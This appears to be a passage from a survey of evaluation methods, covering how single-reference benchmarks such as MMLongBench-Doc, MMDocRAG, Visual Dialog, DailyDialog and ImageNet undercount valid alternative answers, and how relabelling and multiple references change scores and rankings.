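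One question in their study, about a survey on negative campaigning, asks for the largest percentage of voters who had noticed more mudslinging than before. The answer is 92%, and the recorded evidence is a chart on page 7. The same number also appears in the text of page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. A system that returns page 34 has found the answer, but the benchmark scores this as a miss.

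Yuan and colleagues define a fact unit as a single fact needed for the answer. Looking up a company's profit takes one fact unit, while calculating a ratio takes two. They define a copy as an unrecorded place that states the fact by itself. A strict copy must give the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" is only a loose copy of 33%. The equivalent evidence set for a fact contains the recorded places and all the strict copies.

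A search then succeeds if its top k pages include at least one page from each fact unit's set. This combines two of the rules from the bridge example, since any copy of a fact is enough but the system has to find every fact.

#### How common copies are

The researchers checked 160 test questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDFs. Six questions, such as those asking how many charts a report contains, had no particular location for their evidence. Among the other 154 questions, 30 (19.5%, 95% interval 14% to 26%) had a strict copy of a required fact outside the recorded evidence. Financial reports had the most (9 of 17 questions), while none of the 17 questions on tutorials and workshops had one. In 16 of the 30 cases, a copy was in a different form from the recorded evidence, most often a sentence repeating a value from a chart.

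The rate was much higher, at 43%, in an earlier sample of 54 questions that the researchers used to develop their method. They treat the lower figure as their estimate because they fixed the rules before labelling the test questions.

#### The effect on search scores

Across both samples, 46 questions had a strict copy on a different page from the recorded evidence. Yuan and colleagues ran four retrievers on these questions. BM25 and E5 search the text, and ColPali and ColQwen2 search images of the pages.

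| Retriever | Recall@1, recorded pages | Recall@1, equivalent sets | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 19.6% | 43.5% | 23.9 |
| E5 | 19.6% | 39.1% | 19.6 |
| ColPali | 37.0% | 54.3% | 17.4 |
| ColQwen2 | 43.5% | 56.5% | 13.0 |

Recall@1 was therefore 13 to 24 points too low on these questions, or 6 to 11 of the 46. Over all 208 questions with locatable evidence, it was only 3 to 5 points too low. Wrong page numbers in the dataset lowered the scores by another 5 to 10 points, so they had a larger effect overall than the missing copies. The order of the retrievers hardly changed, but the gap between BM25 and ColQwen2 narrowed from 24 points to 13.

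#### The effect on citation scores

MMDocRAG, the other benchmark in the study, gives a system 15 candidate quotes and checks which ones the system cites. In 28% of the questions, a quote missing from the recorded answer could supply a required fact by itself. The benchmark's score is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

If the benchmark records three quotes that state the same fact and a system cites one of them, the system's precision is 1 but its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. The researchers' main correction counts a recorded quote as found if the system's citations cover the facts in it, which raises this F1 to 1. The correction also counts strict copies as correct citations.

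Yuan and colleagues rescored the published outputs of 91 systems on 200 questions. Among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5, rescoring reversed the order of 238 of the 2,080 pairs (11.4%, 95% interval 8.5% to 14.8%). Many of the reversed pairs had been close, but 59% had differed by at least 0.01. Among the 34 systems with an F1 of at least 0.6, rescoring reversed 18.4% of pairs.

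GPT-4.1, working from the images, stayed first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th and GPT-4.1-mini from 10th to 21st, while a version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned by the benchmark's builders rose from 20th to 4th. The two models that fell cited about five quotes per question, while the fine-tuned Qwen models cited at most two. The original rule gave the two that fell extra credit for citing the same fact repeatedly. When the researchers counted copies as correct but left recall unchanged, the order barely moved, so most of the changes in rank come from no longer requiring systems to cite every recorded repeat.

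A system can still raise its score under the corrected rule by repeating a correct fact. If it cites one correct quote and one wrong one, its precision is 0.5. Adding two copies of the correct fact raises its precision to 0.75 and its F1 from 0.67 to 0.86, although the reader learns nothing new. Giving precision credit only once per fact would prevent this.

#### Who labelled the evidence

A language model, Claude, labelled all the evidence by following written instructions. Two people then independently relabelled 60 questions, half of which Claude had marked as having copies. Their agreement with each other was 0.93 on both benchmarks. They confirmed copies for all 15 of the questions Claude had marked in MMLongBench-Doc and for 13 of the 15 in MMDocRAG.

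Claude was more likely to miss copies than to report false ones. Both reviewers found copies in 2 of the 15 questions per benchmark that it had marked as having none. Correcting for this would raise the 19.5% to between 30% and 33%, but the miss rate was estimated from 15 questions and could be from 4% to 38%. One reason for the misses is that the search relied on text, so it could overlook values that appear only in a picture.

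The reversals are less sensitive to these errors. Applying the reviewers' corrections to the questions they had checked reduced the share of reversed pairs from 11.4% to about 10%. Claude's labels also lowered the rank of a Claude model, so favouritism towards its own family is unlikely to explain the result.

Copies also interfere with tests that hide the recorded evidence to see whether a system depends on it. For questions with a copy among the supplied pages, four models still gave 76% to 94% of their correct answers after the researchers hid the recorded evidence. The models lost 41% to 56% of their correct answers only when the researchers also hid every known copy. Hiding the recorded evidence alone would make these answers falsely appear independent of the document. The experiment used only 25 to 32 such questions per model, but the effect is large in all four.

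### Visual Dialog: higher nDCG, lower MRR

Yuan and colleagues changed only the scoring, not the systems. Developers also train systems to improve a particular score, and older work on the Visual Dialog benchmark shows how far this can move two scores apart. In this benchmark, a system sees a picture and a conversation about it, then ranks 100 possible answers to the next question. MRR depends on where the system ranks the recorded answer, which is what a person said in the original conversation.

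The organisers later had several people judge all 100 answers for a small part of the data. Each answer's grade is the share of people who accepted it, and nDCG uses these grades. About 2,000 questions in the training set, or 0.16%, have these grades.

In *Large-scale Pretraining for Visual Dialog*, Murahari, Batra and colleagues (2019) trained a model on the recorded answers and then tuned it on the graded ones. Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020) did the same with a different model in *History for Visual Dialog*. All scores are out of 100.

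| Study | Training | nDCG | MRR | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murahari and colleagues (test set) | Recorded answers | 63.87 | 67.50 | 53.85 |
| | Then graded answers | 74.47 | 50.74 | 37.95 |
| | Then both together | 68.08 | 63.92 | 50.78 |
| Agarwal and colleagues (validation set) | Recorded answers | 60.27 | 64.33 | 51.12 |
| | Then graded answers | 72.22 | 42.38 | 26.94 |
| | Then graded answers, with corrections | 72.18 | 46.92 | 32.09 |

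Tuning on the graded answers raised nDCG by 11 to 12 points and lowered MRR by 17 to 22. Part of the fall in MRR is harmless, because when "no", "nope" and "none" are all correct, a good system need not rank the recorded one first. On the validation set, recorded answers with grades above 0.8 dropped from an average rank of 1.95 to 3.26. A perfect ranker with $m$ equally good answers would place the recorded one at an average rank of $(m+1)/2$, so five or six such answers would be enough to produce an average rank of about 3.26.

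Recorded answers with grades below 0.2 dropped much further, from an average rank of 6.5 to 14.9. Some were probably bad answers, but others were specific answers that the judges could not confirm. When asked the colour of a chair in shadow, the person in the original conversation said "black", while the tuned model chose "I cannot tell". The tuned model in Agarwal and colleagues' study put an answer such as "I can't tell" or "Not sure" first for at least 13 of 97 questions that needed the earlier conversation.

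Agarwal and colleagues also found errors in the grades. The judges had graded 21% of the recorded answers in the graded training data as 0, and 9% of those in the validation data. When the researchers corrected these grades in the training data by hand, MRR recovered by 4.5 points and nDCG stayed almost the same. Labelling errors therefore explain about a fifth of the 22-point fall in MRR.

Neither study measured which model people would rather talk to. The higher nDCG shows that the tuned models gave higher ranks to answers that more judges accepted, but a person asking about a picture might learn more from a plausible guess than from "I cannot tell".

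The organisers picked the challenge winner by nDCG, so teams had a strong reason to tune for it. Later work tried to keep both nDCG and MRR high. *SeqDialN* (2020) reweighted the training on graded answers to limit the damage to the other metrics. *Ensemble of MRR and NDCG models for Visual Dialog* (2021) merged the rankings of two models, one strong on each metric.

### Five references for each reply in DailyDialog

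A dialogue system that writes its own reply is very unlikely to match a recorded reply exactly, so researchers have often used metrics that measure similarity to the recorded reply, called the reference. If somebody phones the emergency services about a break-in and the reference is "When was this break-in?", then "Is anyone hurt?" is also a good reply, but it has no words in common with the reference.

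Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, had crowd workers write four more replies for each of 6,740 points in DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations. A system's reply $y$ then receives its best score against any reference $r$ in the set $R$:

$$\max_{r \in R} d(y,r),$$

where $d$ is the similarity metric. This is the any-accepted-answer rule with partial credit.

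To test the new references, Gupta and colleagues had people rate 500 replies from 1 to 5. Each of 100 conversations had five replies, one from each of four systems and one written by a person. The table gives the rank correlation between the ratings and four of the 11 metrics. BLEU-2, METEOR and ROUGE-L compare wording, and Vector Extrema compares numerical representations of the words.

| Metric | One reference | Five references |
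|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Vector Extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The correlation rose for all 11 metrics. With one reference, BLEU-2 also scored human replies lower on average than replies from three of the four systems. With several references, human replies scored well above those of the best system, at 0.16 against 0.11. That comparison may slightly favor the human replies, because the same worker wrote all four new replies to a conversation, and one of them served as the human entry.

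The systems are long out of date, but the result is still a useful test of the scoring rule. Extra references clearly helped, but even the best metric only weakly predicted how people would rate a single reply.

### ImageNet: from one label to several

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, has the same problem in classification. Each photograph has one recorded label, usually the class name that someone searched for to find it. A photograph of a desk with a computer, monitor and keyboard may be labeled only "desktop computer".

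Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images. Six models proposed labels, and five people checked the proposals for each of the 24,889 images where any model disagreed with the original label. The resulting set, ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images; the researchers dropped the other images because no label seemed right. A model's first prediction counts as correct if it matches any accepted label.

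Models improved less on the new ReaL labels than on the original ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Two leading models, Noisy Student and BiT-L, were 0.83 points apart on the original labels and 0.01 apart on ReaL. The original labels matched an accepted ReaL label for 90.0% of images, and both models scored slightly higher than that.

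Beyer and colleagues showed that the models had learned which of several correct labels the dataset was likely to record. They calculated how often a classifier would match the recorded label if it knew every accepted label and picked one at random. For images recorded as "desktop computer", it would match 29.9% of the time, but Noisy Student matched 71.1% of the time. The rankers that placed MS MARCO's recorded passages above other top-graded ones may similarly have learned which passages the dataset was likely to record.

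#### Later relabelling

The ReaL labels were still incomplete. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that a later check of the remaining errors on images with several ReaL labels found nearly half to be valid alternatives. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) presents new labels for 625 of the classes, with several labels for about 40% of the images.

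The same group then relabelled the full validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the images had several correct labels. Most researchers still report accuracy on the original 2012 labels.

Multimodal language models scored 5 to 6 points higher on the new labels, while models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and EVA-02, the most accurate model in the study, went from 91.33% to 91.38%. The original labels therefore overstated EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 by about five points, probably because EVA-02 had learned the dataset's labelling patterns in training.

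Volkov and colleagues call the any-label rule permissive, because an image with eight accepted labels gives a model eight ways to be right. They therefore also cropped the images so that each crop contains one labelled object, which makes a single correct answer reasonable again. This works for photographs, where annotators can draw a box around each object. A vague search query can't be divided this way, although its author could sometimes make it more specific if asked.

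### How many references are enough

Gupta and colleagues repeated their comparison with different numbers of references. The correlation with human ratings rose quickly until there were three to five references, then more slowly, and levelled off at about eight. They conclude that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough.

A plateau does not prove that the set is complete. Suppose half of all people would give the same common answer, and the other half would divide evenly among ten rarer ones. An evaluator asks people one at a time and records each new answer:

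| People asked | Chance that the next person's answer is still unrecorded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 50 | 4% |

The first few people supply the common answer, and each additional person adds few new ones. Similarity metrics can work with fewer references than a benchmark that requires an exact match, because a rare reply may still resemble a recorded one.

The right number of accepted answers also depends on the question. Gupta and colleagues point out that "Would you like to dance?" allows fewer replies than "What did you do yesterday?", and suggest collecting more references for open-ended questions. An evaluator can use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop collecting. Under this estimate, the chance that the next person will give a new answer is roughly the number of answers given by exactly one person, divided by the number of people asked.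 If 20 people have responded and six answers were each given by only one person, that chance is about 30%.

Collecting more labels does not help if the annotators have no clear rule for what to include. Earlier relabelling projects found several labels on 11% to 22% of ImageNet's images, while Volkov and colleagues found them on 33%. Their annotators at first tried to label every visible object, including some only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The researchers solved this by telling annotators to label only objects that stand out at first glance.

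Each new reference may also be wrong, and a system that produces something similar to a wrong reference still gets credit. In a check of DailyDialog's new replies, people rated 5% as inappropriate. If these errors are independent, about 19% of conversations have at least one inappropriate reply among the four new ones.

Gupta and colleagues note that extra references also raise the scores of dull replies. Adding more judges would not necessarily fix this. If most people agree that nobody can tell the colour of the chair in shadow, asking more of them will only make the high grade for "I cannot tell" more certain. When matching any accepted answer earns full credit, a dull reply and a helpful one can both receive it, and only a direct comparison would show which one people prefer.
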